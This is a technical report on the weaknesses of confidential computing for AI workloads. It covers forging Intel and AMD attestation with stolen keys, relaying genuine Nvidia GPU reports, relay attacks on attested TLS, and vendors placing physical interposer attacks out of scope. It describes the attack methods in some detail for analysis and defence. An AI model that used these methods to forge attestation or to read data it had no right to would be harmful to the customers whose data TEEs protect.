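AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary because the attack depended on the flaw from 2021. Asad and colleagues note that AMD had patched that flaw. The patch offers little reassurance, though, because the flaw is in the start-up program built permanently into the chip, which cannot block a return to older firmware. AMD had relied on the VCEK to reveal such a return to verifiers, but a thief with the root seed can sign as any firmware version. To exclude this forgery, a verifier would have to reject the affected chips or rely on evidence from outside the report.

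### Many machines with one identity

A thief with one PCK can create any number of attestation keys and present each as a different server. Suppose a network gives one vote to every server with a valid quote and has 300 honest members. An attacker would normally need 301 servers to outvote them. With the PCK from one server, the attacker can run the other 300 members they need as ordinary programs.

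All the false servers would share one processor identity, because their quotes depend on the same PCK certificate. If the network recorded these identities and allowed each to join only once, the attacker would need keys from 301 processors. The attacker could reuse the recording equipment but would need access to hundreds of servers.

One server can run many confidential virtual machines, and all of their quotes identify the same processor, so a repeated identity doesn't prove fraud. To spot fraud this way, a cloud customer would have to know how many of its machines should be on each server. A verifier can also compare only the quotes it sees. If the attacker used the key once with a hospital and once with a bank, neither would notice the repeated identity unless they shared their records.

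If someone finds too many machines using one identity, Intel can revoke the PCK's certificate, and AMD can revoke a VCEK's. All forged reports under that certificate then fail verification, but so do the genuine server's reports, because the same key signs both and a verifier can't tell them apart by their signatures.

Checking for duplicate identities would not have protected the Secret network. An attacker who wants a shared master key, or one hospital's records, needs only one false machine. They can switch off the genuine server so that only the false machine is using its identity.

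On AMD servers, customers may be unable to make the comparison. The VCEK's certificate reveals the chip's identity, which some cloud companies don't want their customers to see. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD offers these companies another key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), whose certificate omits it. A customer can then confirm that a genuine AMD chip signed the report, but can't tell whether two reports came from the same chip. The VLEK is no better protected against theft than the VCEK, because the cloud company delivers it to the chip over a channel that the VCEK secures.

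## Whether GPU evidence is tied to the machine that presents it

AI workloads run mostly on GPUs. An Nvidia GPU in confidential mode signs reports with its own attestation key, which none of the attacks on processors exposed. A customer needs to know that the GPU is genuine, but also needs evidence that it is attached to the virtual machine described in the processor's quote, and that this virtual machine is at the other end of the customer's connection. This evidence is called binding. Without it, an operator can present a genuine report from a GPU that is not running the customer's work.

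### From the fused key to the encrypted channel

Nvidia has published few details of its attestation chain, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed it on an H100, mainly by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip. The chain begins at manufacture, when Nvidia burns a unique Device Identity Key into the GPU's fuses and issues a certificate for the key.

When the GPU starts, code built permanently into the chip checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, and later pieces go through similar checks. The driver leaves some of this firmware in unprotected memory for the GPU to collect, so without the checks the GPU could run firmware that the host had altered. The GPU then derives its attestation key from a fused secret and the measurements of its firmware, so different firmware gives a different key. It signs a certificate for the attestation key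 with the Device Identity Key.

A verifier program inside the confidential virtual machine examines the GPU. Five certificates connect the attestation key to Nvidia's root certificate. The GPU supplies two and the driver supplies three, but the verifier replaces the root with its own copy in case someone has compromised the driver. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked. Then it requests the GPU's report, which contains 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings. *EnclaveX* (2026) adds that the GPU includes a random number in the report before signing it. The verifier compares the hashes with the values Nvidia publishes for that version of the driver and firmware. If they match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

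In a separate exchange, the driver and the GPU agree on a master secret for the encrypted channel through SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices and setting up keys. On the H100, they derive 44 keys from that secret for different kinds of traffic. The channels that copy data between the two also use a counter that advances with every message, so an old ciphertext fails the check if someone resends it. The processor's own memory lacks this freshness protection.

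### A genuine report from somebody else's GPU

These checks are meant to let the virtual machine verify the GPU, but the hospital from the earlier example is elsewhere and has to rely on the processor's quote. The measurement in the quote shows that the virtual machine contains the expected driver and verifier. The hospital infers that this software would have rejected a bad GPU, and therefore that the attached GPU is sound. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on clusters of servers, calls the CPU "the attestation trust anchor" for this arrangement.

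The hospital could also check the GPU's report itself to confirm that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware. But according to Gu and colleagues, the report contains nothing that identifies the server or the virtual machine. The random number doesn't tie the report to a particular machine either, because whoever receives it can forward it to any GPU they have access to.

Chuang and colleagues exploited this in the TEE.fail experiment on the dstack toolkit by pairing forged TDX quotes with a report from a genuine Nvidia GPU in another computer. An attacker using their method against the hospital would run its software on an ordinary computer with no TEE and forward the hospital's random number to the GPU in the other computer. The hospital would find both signatures valid and send its patient records, which the attacker could read.

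Chuang and colleagues did not break any Nvidia key or component. The GPU report accurately described the GPU that signed it, but the quote described a virtual machine that did not exist. Because nobody had stolen a GPU key, Nvidia could not have prevented the deception by revoking one.

An attacker could also rent the second GPU. When *Confidential LLM Inference* appeared in September 2025, Azure and Google Cloud both offered H100s with confidential mode enabled. A tenant can legitimately request a report from a rented GPU, and the cloud company has no obvious way to tell that the report is meant for someone else's customer.

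### Which guarantees depend on which chip

A stolen CPU key and a stolen GPU key would have different effects. With only a CPU key, an attacker can fake the whole virtual machine and present a GPU report from another machine, as in the dstack experiment. The customer's data is then exposed as soon as it arrives.

Suppose instead that the attacker has stolen only a GPU's attestation key and the means to complete its key exchange, and the processor has not been compromised. The hypervisor decides which device a virtual machine receives, and Nvidia's threat model includes an operator who detaches GPUs or moves them between machines. The attacker could connect a device that imitates the GPU. The genuine virtual machine would check the device's attestation report, find it valid and encrypt data for the device. Data that never left the virtual machine would stay protected, but an AI workload has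 to send its model and prompts to the GPU, so those would be exposed.

| Keys the attacker has | Data kept in the virtual machine | Data meant for the GPU | Real GPU needed for the deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU only | Exposed | Exposed | Yes, to supply a report |
| GPU only | Protected | Exposed | No |
| CPU and GPU | Exposed | Exposed | No |

An attacker who has extracted the CPU key can get around a secure GPU key by borrowing a GPU. The secure key may still limit how many GPUs the attacker can pretend to have. The GPU's certificate identifies the individual device, so a verifier that kept records could notice several supposed servers presenting the same GPU. As with repeated processor identities, two verifiers that don't compare records would miss a GPU presented once to each.

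An attacker can also break into a genuine virtual machine without stealing any attestation key. DDRop let attackers read a TDX machine's memory in plaintext. That memory contains the driver's session keys, which could in principle be used to decrypt the traffic to the GPU. Gu and colleagues reach the same conclusion about compromised virtual machines in general, which hold all the sensitive code and data before it goes to the GPU and have full privileges to configure the GPU. In such an attack, the GPU and its report would both be genuine, and the GPU would actually do the work.

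### Why the interposers do not reach the GPU's memory

An H100 has no memory slot where an interposer could fit, because its main memory is inside the same sealed package as the GPU. To record traffic between the two, an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside. Gu and colleagues describe dense wiring and protective layers that make this difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Nvidia's threat model excludes this attack. Since the H100 does not encrypt this memory, only the packaging protects its contents from a physical attacker.

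An interposer on the host still gives access to much of the same data, because prompts and model weights pass through the virtual machine's memory on their way to the GPU.

Gu and colleagues review attacks on Nvidia GPUs, including ones that use electromagnetic measurements, leaks through shared caches, weak separation between tenants of one GPU, and injected code. None of the attacks they list extracts the attestation key of a data-centre GPU, which is modest evidence that the key is safe. But much of the design is secret, so researchers have had less information about it than about Intel's and AMD's processors. Gu and colleagues could not establish which of two security processors inside the chip produces the attestation report, because an Nvidia talk and Nvidia's patents contradict each other. A key that never crosses a memory bus can still be vulnerable to the chip's owner, as researchers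 showed by disturbing the voltage of AMD's Secure Processor. Proposals to verify the location of AI chips with keys in the GPU would give owners another reason to try to extract the keys.

### The customer's connection

The remaining link is between the virtual machine and the customer. Most secure internet connections use TLS, which begins with a handshake. The client and server each send half of a key exchange and combine the halves into a shared secret. The server then signs the exchange with a private key to prove its identity. Attested TLS adds attestation evidence, so the client also learns what software it is connected to.

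Since 2025, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several co-authors have found two ways to defeat this. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) calls the first a diversion attack. An attacker who controls the network and has the attestation key of any one machine anywhere redirects a connection meant for a particular provider to that machine. Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard both allowed this. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) explains that both send the attestation evidence in place of the server's usual certificate. The client then knows that it has reached a genuine TEE, but not whose it is.

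TEE.fail, WireTap and BadRAM gave the attackers a machine whose evidence they could falsify. Diversion requires such a machine, but redirecting a stranger's connection to it is a further step. Sardar therefore overstates the results somewhat in writing that these attacks have since exploited diversion in practice.

In a relay attack, by contrast, the attacker needs no attestation key at all. They forward the client's request to a genuine machine and present its evidence as their own. A protocol can try to prevent this by putting a value from the connection into the part of the report that the virtual machine fills in. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven such values for evidence sent during the handshake:

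- a random number from the TLS handshake
- a separate random number sent for attestation
- an "early exporter", which both sides compute from the client's first message
- the server's public key
- three combinations of the last three

They modelled each in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol while treating the underlying cryptography as unbreakable. The property they wanted was

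$$\mathrm{Client}(e, x) \wedge \mathrm{Server}(e, y) \Rightarrow x = y$$

If a client accepts evidence $e$ on a connection with secret $x$, and a server produced $e$ on a connection with secret $y$, then $x$ and $y$ must be the same. During a relay they differ, because the attacker shares one secret with the client and another with the genuine machine. ProVerif found a relay attack on all seven methods.

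The random numbers don't tie the evidence to a particular machine, because the attacker can forward them. The attacker gets a borrowed GPU to sign a fresh report in the same way. The early exporter also fails, because it depends only on the client's first message, which the attacker has received.

Methods that include the server's public key are harder to defeat because the attacker also needs the matching private key, which the server must use to sign the handshake. The hospital's exchange in the first example used one of these methods. The virtual machine put a hash of the random number and its new public key into the report, so relay would not work unless the private key had leaked. A server with a leaked private key has already lost the protection of TLS, so the finding is arguably less dramatic for these methods than "all seven failed" suggests.

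Sardar and colleagues reply that the key may leak or be available outside the TEE, for instance because another system generated it and delivered it to the virtual machine. TEE.fail gives their assumption some support by extracting private keys from OpenSSL inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. A key can also be guessable from the start. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) points to a flaw in some AMD Zen 5 processors, which could return poor random numbers while signalling success. An attestation report contains the hash of a public key but no evidence of how the virtual machine generated the private one.

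The flaw affected working products. It received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 in March 2026, one draft standard was withdrawn in July, and the company Privasys moved to a different design in September. According to an analysis by Sardar and colleagues, Meta's AI system and Contrast, from the German company Edgeless Systems, were still vulnerable that month. In a talk also titled *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar says that the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively without finding the relay attack.

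### Tying evidence to one connection

Sardar proposes sending the evidence after the handshake. By then, both sides can derive a value from the secrets of the completed connection, and the virtual machine puts that value into its report. An attacker in the middle has a separate connection to each side, with different secrets, so evidence from one does not match the other. Sardar knows of no attack on this approach but helped design it, and the formal proof was still in progress in April 2026.

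*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, which works without changes to existing programs. It uses the server's half of the key exchange, a number $Y$ that the server generates afresh for each connection, and puts this hash in the report:

$$b = H(\text{server role},\ \text{group},\ Y)$$

The group is the mathematical setting both sides have agreed to use. The client computes the same hash from the $Y$ it received. If an attacker substitutes their own $Y$, the hashes differ. If the attacker passes on the genuine $Y$, they cannot compute the shared secret, so they can only forward encrypted traffic.

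Sardar and colleagues argue that the value in the report must include a shared secret to prevent relay. TLSLatch uses $Y$, which is public, but attests it only if it belongs to an active connection inside the protected virtual machine. Its security therefore depends on the software that makes this check, since an attacker who got that software to attest a $Y$ from outside the virtual machine could relay again.

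Neither repair would have helped against TEE.fail, because an attacker with a stolen Intel key writes the quote and can fill in the correct value for their own connection. To reject such a quote, the customer has to check which processor signed it. The certificates that Sakurai proposes would allow this, because they list the identifiers of the processors an organisation manages. A forged quote still contains the identifier of the processor whose key was stolen, so a customer who accepts only certified processors would reject it unless the key came from one of those. But the method covers processors and does not connect a GPU to them.

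### Securing the link to the GPU

Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO are meant to let a GPU read and write a confidential virtual machine's private memory directly. Today the GPU can't do this, so the driver encrypts the data and puts it in a shared buffer outside the protected memory, and the GPU reads it from there.

This takes time and leaves gaps. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypted the content of its commands to the GPU but not most of the accompanying control data, such as pointers to the next command. A hostile host could see when the driver issued commands and alter the pointers to reorder, repeat or omit those commands. With the newer technologies, the processor and GPU would encrypt the whole PCIe link in hardware, and the virtual machine would authenticate the device before admitting it to private memory. Linux gained initial support for link encryption and device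 authentication in February 2026. But according to Gu and colleagues, release notes for a recent Nvidia driver still list only the shared-buffer method for both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

Link encryption would make it harder for an operator to interfere with the connection between a genuine virtual machine and its GPU. It would not have stopped the relay on dstack, where there was no genuine virtual machine and no link to protect. The customer would rely on evidence signed with the CPU's key to know that the link was encrypted, and the attackers could sign that evidence too.

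The same limit applies to servers with many GPUs. On the H100, Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode lets one confidential virtual machine use several GPUs but leaves the NVLink connections between them unencrypted for speed. Gu and colleagues expect Blackwell's NVLink encryption to require separate keys for each pair of GPUs, or 28 pairs for eight GPUs. A GPU without those keys could not read its neighbours' traffic. But a remote customer still judges the whole system from a TDX quote and Nvidia's GPU attestation, as Asad and Grunseid describe for Blackwell. The quote is the customer's evidence that the GPUs belong to the confidential virtual machine.

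Composite attestation combines the two kinds of evidence. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a company prove, for example, which dataset it used to train a model. The virtual machine obtains an attestation token from the GPU and includes it in the measurements that go into the TDX quote. Because the quote covers a particular token, an operator with two genuine servers can't combine a quote from one with a GPU report from the other. On TDX with an H100, the system added less than 11% to the time of common operations.

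Here too, someone who can forge the quote can include a borrowed token. Chantasantitam and colleagues used an automated prover to confirm that their protocol is secure in a model that includes an attacker who tries to learn the signing key. But they exclude devices on the memory bus and physically swapped GPUs, so the proof does not cover the method Chuang and colleagues used to get the key.

Adding the virtual machine's identity to the GPU's report would not be enough to tie the report to that machine. An attacker who rents a GPU also controls the virtual machine that uses it, and could have the GPU sign whatever identity the customer expects. To avoid relying on the CPU's key, the customer would have to encrypt data to a key inside the GPU, and the GPU would have to measure the code before running it on that data. Without that measurement, the attacker could load a program that copied the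 data out. Nvidia's design lets the virtual machine control what code the GPU runs, and the customer knows that machine's identity only from the CPU's quote.

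## What vendors mean when they put physical attacks out of scope

A customer's evidence that a GPU is protected depends on a processor from Intel or AMD. Both companies responded to the 2025 interposer attacks by placing them outside the threat model, the stated list of attackers and attacks that a design is meant to withstand. A chipmaker does not promise to protect against an out-of-scope attack or to fix the weakness it exploits. Many customers did not know this, partly because AMD, Nvidia and companies that use their chips had described the same technology as protection against people with physical access.

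### What the documents exclude

*Strengthening VM Isolation with Integrity Protection and More*, AMD's January 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP, includes two kinds of physical attack in its table of potential threats. The first is offline analysis of memory, such as a cold boot attack, in which someone cuts the power and reads the memory chips before their contents fade. AMD says its encryption can block this. The second is active corruption of memory, such as manipulating the memory bus while a virtual machine is running. AMD puts this out of scope, saying such attacks are "very complex" and need considerable local access and resources.

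Cold boot attacks are easier to resist than interposer attacks because the attacker gets only one copy of the ciphertext, and the processor that could decrypt it is no longer running. An interposer can repeatedly record the ciphertext at the same address or replay old ciphertext for the processor to decrypt.

The white paper also states a basic principle of SEV-SNP: if a virtual machine can read a private page, it must read the value it last wrote there. DDRop breaks this principle by making writes disappear. AMD intended the principle to hold against software attacks, but readers can see that limit only by combining the principle with the later paragraph on physical access.

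On 30 September 2025, AMD cited the exclusion as its reason for not releasing a mitigation for Battering RAM. It gave the same reason for TEE.fail on 28 October, in bulletin SB-3040. Both bulletins refer to the table from 2020. The table clearly covers Battering RAM, which changes the data that memory returns. Its coverage of TEE.fail, which SB-3040 describes as an attack on confidentiality, is less clear. TEE.fail records a running machine's bus without corrupting anything, and neither physical threat in the table matches that.

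A later AMD paper, *AMD Memory Encryption* (Kaplan, Powell and Woller, 2021), promised "strong protection" against "DRAM interface snooping", which means listening to the memory bus and would include such recording. It describes the encryption that SEV-SNP builds on, and its threat model includes an attacker with physical access to the memory chips. AMD's developer page lists this paper alongside the one from 2020.

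Intel excludes physical attacks that record data as well as those that alter it. In its 28 October 2025 announcement on TEE.fail, Intel repeated its earlier position on WireTap and Battering RAM, that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. The Hacker News reported that Intel, AMD and the chip designer Arm had told the Battering RAM researchers that physical attacks were "currently" outside their threat models.

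Researchers told Intel and AMD about DDRop before publishing it in September 2026. The companies' existing statements excluded it. Intel had applied its exclusion to an active interposer, and AMD had told the journalist Dan Goodin in October 2025 that bus interposition on a running machine was out of scope, as he reported in the Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

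According to Goodin, Nvidia excludes physical attacks from its threat model, as Intel and AMD do, but *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that hardware encryption of the PCIe link guards against physical attacks on that link. Nvidia responded to TEE.fail by saying that physical controls, together with controls such as those in TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. The TDX controls offer little reassurance, because the TEE.fail researchers had presented a borrowed GPU report alongside forged TDX quotes.

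### Excluded attacks that AMD repaired

When a vendor puts physical attacks out of scope, it means that it hasn't promised to protect against them. It doesn't mean that the product has no vulnerability or that an attack is unlikely in practice. AMD's responses to five pieces of research show the difference.

| Date | Research | AMD's position | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | BadRAM | Medium severity | Check for aliases at boot |
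| September 2025 | Battering RAM | Outside the threat model | No mitigation |
| October 2025 | TEE.fail | Outside the threat model | No mitigation |
| May 2026 | TDXRay | No new vulnerabilities in AMD products | Advice to programmers |
| August 2026 | Running code on the Secure Processor | Outside the threat model | Firmware updates |

AMD does not deny that the excluded attacks work. SB-3040 states that the researchers "successfully executed" theirs. By contrast, AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) states that the study of the same name introduces no new vulnerabilities, although AMD lists four series of EPYC processors as affected. The study examines what confidential virtual machines leak through the processor components they share with other software.

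AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) concerns an attack that requires physical access. AMD says the attack falls outside the threat model, but it decided to fix the flaw anyway as an additional layer of defence. It had also fixed BadRAM, which usually requires access to a memory module. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* attributes BadRAM's medium rating to the high barrier for attackers. Firmware could fix both flaws but not the ones behind Battering RAM and TEE.fail, so AMD's decisions seem to depend more on whether it can fix a flaw than on whether an attack requires physical access. Asad and colleagues observe that AMD has begun to narrow the category of attacks it excludes.

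The exclusion also affects whether a flaw appears in security records. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel did not assign TEE.fail a CVE, which is an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Companies use the catalogue to find out which of their systems need attention, so a company that relied on it could miss the attack.

Counts of reported vulnerabilities can mislead in a similar way. Intel's *2026 Platform Security Report* points out that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities than Intel in its confidential computing firmware from 2023 to 2025. This comparison covers only firmware, so it doesn't reflect the lack of freshness in both companies' memory encryption, which is a hardware property.

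### The argument for the exclusion

The vendors' case is spread over several statements and has three premises:

1. The servers stand in guarded buildings, so few people can reach the memory bus.
2. A customer can distrust a cloud company as operator of the software and still trust it as physical host.
3. Full protection against physical attacks would cost too much.

The argument for putting physical attacks out of scope is that chip makers can reasonably handle software attacks and leave physical security to whoever runs the building. AMD told Goodin that a modern data centre has several layers of security beyond SEV-SNP. Asad and colleagues describe the division between operator and host. Intel argues from cost.

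### Guarded buildings

Goodin calls the protection against physical and supply-chain attacks at Amazon, Microsoft and Google extremely robust. Bus attacks also require control of the hypervisor, which a large company can deny its technicians, and an intruder risks being recorded by a camera or an access log. But one of the TEE.fail devices fits in a 17-inch briefcase, and DDRop takes minutes to install, so good security makes an attack much riskier but not impossible.

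Vendors also recommend confidential computing for places with weaker physical security. Kaplan and colleagues suggested full memory encryption for government data centres and for small or remote company sites with "more limited physical security". According to Goodin, all three chip makers promote TEEs for servers at the edge of a network, which are often in remote places where physical access is a leading threat. The assumption that servers are physically secure is weakest for blockchain networks that admit servers from anywhere.

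Even an excellent data centre can protect only its own servers. Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples rents an Intel machine there, and a dishonest administrator controls the hypervisor but can't enter the server hall. The administrator could buy a similar server, take it home and extract its provisioning certification key with TEE.fail. They could then run the hospital's software without protection and use the key to forge a quote that answers the hospital's attestation request. The hospital would release its patient records although nobody had touched the data centre's hardware. The data centre's physical security therefore protects the hospital's data only if the hospital can also verify that the quote came from a server in that data centre.

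### One company in two roles

Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEEs separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. Excluding physical attacks weakens this separation because the company running the chip becomes responsible for part of its security.

One company is usually both host and operator, but Asad and colleagues explain that treating the hypervisor as hostile is a worst-case assumption and does not imply that the company is dishonest. An honest company with careful guards can still have a bug in its hypervisor. Someone in another country who exploits that bug gains control of the software but can't open the server, so the customer can consistently distrust the software and trust the host.

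The distinction does not hold if the company itself is the attacker, since the same managers direct the administrators and the technicians. It also fails if a government can order the company to open a server, although Goodin notes that it is unclear whether a valid subpoena could force a cloud company to attack its own TEEs. A company can tell a court that it has no means of reading its customers' memory, but this is harder to argue when researchers have published the designs for a device that does it on current Intel servers.

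In the threat model that Asad and colleagues describe, technicians with access to switched-off servers are untrusted, but whoever hosts the running servers is trusted. An insider or supplier can get around this distinction by fitting an interposer during shipping or installation and using it once the server is running.

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that hardware vendors provide ways to detect meaningful changes to hardware during shipping. The checks they describe authenticate chips and firmware. These checks would not reveal an interposer, because it changes neither the chips nor the firmware, and attestation reports do not list the circuit boards between a processor and its memory.

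### The cost of full protection

Intel told Goodin that full protection against physical attacks on memory would bring significant trade-offs in the total cost of buying and running a server, and that it was still looking for a better balance. Extending the first SGX's counter tree to a terabyte of memory would add storage and delay, which supports Intel's claim about the trade-offs.

This is a good argument against protecting all memory by default, but a weaker one against protecting only a small region that holds signing enclaves and page tables. It also doesn't rule out that some customers would accept a slower server in return for stronger protection.

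AMD treats physical attacks differently depending on the product. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that the company is building protection against attacks through the back of the silicon into its Versal line of programmable chips. This protection would not secure a server's memory bus, but it shows that AMD considers some physical attacks worth defending against.

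In 2020, AMD put bus attacks out of scope on the grounds that they were complex and needed considerable resources. That reason is much less convincing now that attackers can build DDRop cheaply from published designs. In its 2025 bulletins, AMD refers readers to the old table without reconsidering the reason.

Asad and colleagues argue that the recent attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude physical attacks. The attacks do confirm that AMD would mislead customers if it claimed to protect against physical attacks, but customers may still need that protection, depending on where the servers are and who might want the data.

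### Public claims that leave out the exclusion

Customers can take the exclusion into account only if they know about it. Goodin found that none of the three chip makers displayed it prominently, and collected public statements that contradict or obscure it. HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, was surprised that Intel and AMD put physical access out of scope "when it's the entire point". He told Goodin that buyers of confidential computing in the cloud find it hard to know what they are getting.

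Nvidia claimed that its technology protects against cloud providers and "anyone with physical access to the servers". Meta, which uses SEV-SNP for AI features in WhatsApp, made nearly the same claim, paraphrasing the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. The Signal messaging service told users that encryption keys in SGX never leave the processor and that the server's owners therefore cannot access them. TEE.fail and Battering RAM contradict these assurances.

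Other statements are accurate but easy to misread. In a post about possible uses of TEEs for private chats, Anthropic wrote that TEEs include protections against physical attacks. This is true of cold boot attacks, but a reader could reasonably take it to cover interposer attacks too. In slides from 2021, Brijesh Singh of AMD recommended SEV-SNP for any situation where "the hosting environment cannot be trusted", then limited its physical protection to "offline" attacks.

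Goodin also criticises Cloudflare for saying that AMD's memory encryption would protect data on a stolen server, but this claim is better founded than the others. A thief who unplugs a server has to attack it offline, as in a cold boot attack, and the processor generates a new memory key when it restarts. The claim would fail only if the thief kept the server running or had attached a device beforehand.

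The claims also spread through publications that readers may regard as independent. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an appendix to a security guide from the policy research institute RAND, reports that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". It attributes the claim to Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets for customers, and cites its homepage. It adds no caveat and then lists SEV, TDX and SGX among the available products. A reader choosing protection for an AI system could conclude that these products resist physical attacks that Intel and AMD put out of scope.

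Such claims continued after TEE.fail. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* stated that AMD's memory encryption on PCs makes snooping on the memory bus useless. TEE.fail had not tested that feature directly, but had noted that the encryption engine behind it is deterministic.

Some companies have added their own protection. Meta told Goodin that WhatsApp's system would stop TEE.fail attackers from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that they could extract secrets from the AMD TEE.

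### What a buyer can infer

Confidential computing still protects against many attackers who would succeed on an ordinary rented server, especially remote intruders who take over the hypervisor. Software attacks such as *Mior* can sometimes break this protection too, but they are within the threat model, and AMD responded to *Mior* with new firmware.

The table applies the vendors' stated limits to different attackers.

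| Attacker | Controls the hypervisor | Physical access | Within the vendors' promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Yes | None | Yes |
| Thief with removed memory modules | No | To the modules only | Yes, according to AMD |
| Administrator using a key stolen from another server | Yes | To the other server | No |
| Administrator and technician working together | Yes | To the customer's server | No |
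| Cloud company, by choice or under legal order | Yes | To the customer's server | No |

The technology can therefore still benefit a buyer who mainly fears remote intruders, but one who wants to keep data from the cloud company itself, or from a government with authority over it, can't rely on the chip makers' assurances. Attestation shows that the protection is switched on, but the buyer still has to trust the company's promise not to tamper with the hardware. Whether the company can keep that promise depends on its staff, its suppliers and its freedom to refuse an order.

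## Proof of who holds a machine and where it stands

A hospital that trusts a cloud company to guard its servers must still check that a quote came from one of them. Otherwise, a dishonest administrator can fool it with quotes forged using a key from a server at home. To check, the hospital needs custody evidence, which shows who physically controls a machine or where it stands. This evidence is usually an endorsement, a signed statement about a particular machine from someone other than the chipmaker. Some kinds of custody evidence fail against an attacker who can forge quotes.

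### A guarded hall and a garage

Two TDX servers running the same software and firmware sign the same measurements, version numbers and settings, even if one is in a guarded data center and the other is in a garage. Only their identifiers differ. Intel puts each server's identifier in the certificate for its provisioning certification key (PCK), but the certificate doesn't name the owner. Without a list of known identifiers to compare it with, a verifier can't use the identifier to tell who holds the server or where it is.

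Flashbots, which runs BuilderNet, says in its essay *Mind the Gap* that companies with a cloud contract often rely on a machine's network address to establish where it is. The address shows where a connection enters the provider's network, but a machine there could forward the traffic to hardware elsewhere. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) also reject satellite positioning and network-delay measurements, which others propose for locating exported AI chips, as too imprecise or dependent on extra hardware.

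### Lists of approved processors

The simplest remedy is for a cloud company or network to publish the identifiers of the processors it holds. On Intel servers, the usual identifier is the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID). The verifier reads the PPID from the PCK certificate that accompanies the quote and looks it up in the published list.

This works even against an attacker who has extracted a PCK from a server in a garage. Intel signed the certificate that contains the PPID, so every quote forged with that key identifies the garage server, which is not on the list.

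Google now publishes such a list. In mid-2026, it still offered no endorsement for its ordinary confidential virtual machines, although *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reported that it was working on one. By August, Flashbots had added Google's new "provenance check" for TDX to its verification software. A verifier can check with one web request whether a PPID belongs to a Google machine. According to Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, the list also records the machine's physical zone and when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates.

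Google also writes the virtual machine's project number, zone and instance number into a field of the quote. This lets the hospital tell its own virtual machine from one that another Google customer started with the same software. An attacker with a stolen PCK can put any value in that field, so the field is useful only together with the PPID lookup.

### Clouds that vouch for their own machines

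Some cloud companies sign evidence about their machines themselves. Microsoft, for example, gives each confidential virtual machine on Azure a virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a software version of a component that records and signs hashes of the software a computer starts. Microsoft certifies the virtual TPM's signing key, so a verifier who follows the certificates to Microsoft's root learns that the TPM belongs to a machine in Azure.

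In exchange, the customer learns less from the processor. *Physical integrity* explains that the launch measurement in an Azure TDX quote covers Microsoft's paravisor, a layer of software beneath the customer's operating system. The measurements of the customer's own software come from the virtual TPM, which the paravisor runs. Microsoft has published the paravisor's source code, but outsiders can't rebuild it to confirm that it matches the running program.

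Microsoft also offers a service that checks the evidence and signs the result. The June 2024 article *TEE engineering Part 1* describes the service's signature as a statement that an enclave is running in Microsoft's cloud and not in a laboratory for hardware attacks. The statement is reliable only if the service checks more than the quote's validity, because otherwise an attacker could submit a forged quote and receive a genuine signature.

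In the TEE.fail experiments, Chuang and colleagues found that BuilderNet's check for whether a machine was on Azure relied on the TDX quote, which they could forge. On Azure, a field in the quote links the virtual TPM to the processor. Someone who can forge the quote can fill in this field, so it no longer shows that the two belong together.

AWS Nitro does not have this weakness because it uses no Intel key. AWS signs one document that contains the software's measurements, and the verifier follows one chain of certificates to AWS's root. The verifier knows that, according to AWS, this software is running on an AWS machine. But *Physical integrity* points out that Nitro lacks the memory encryption of a TEE and relies on Amazon's hypervisor for isolation. Nitro therefore offers no protection against an Amazon employee with physical access.

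Google's comparable service, Confidential Space, issues tokens signed by Google but runs only containers (packaged applications), not whole virtual machines. On AMD servers, the VLEK, the signing key that hides a chip's identity, also provides some evidence of who holds the machine. AMD derives the key from a seed it keeps for each cloud company, and Sakurai notes that the key's certificate ties an attestation report to that company. AMD intends the VLEK for cloud companies, so a hospital with its own servers could not use it.

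### Endorsements signed by the owner

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) would let any owner of Intel servers provide custody evidence. It is a signed file stating that the server with a given Platform Instance Identity (PIID) belongs to a named owner. The server generates its PIID when it first boots, and the PIID appears in its PCK certificate. The verifier compares the PIID in the endorsement with the one that accompanies the quote. If they match and the verifier trusts the signer, the endorsement establishes who owns the server.

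The owner's name proves nothing on its own, since anyone can create an endorsement that names Google as the owner of a server it doesn't own. The specification *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) allows the signer and the owner to be different organisations, so a cloud company can sign for a customer. The verifier has to decide beforehand which signers to trust, and Intel doesn't provide a list.

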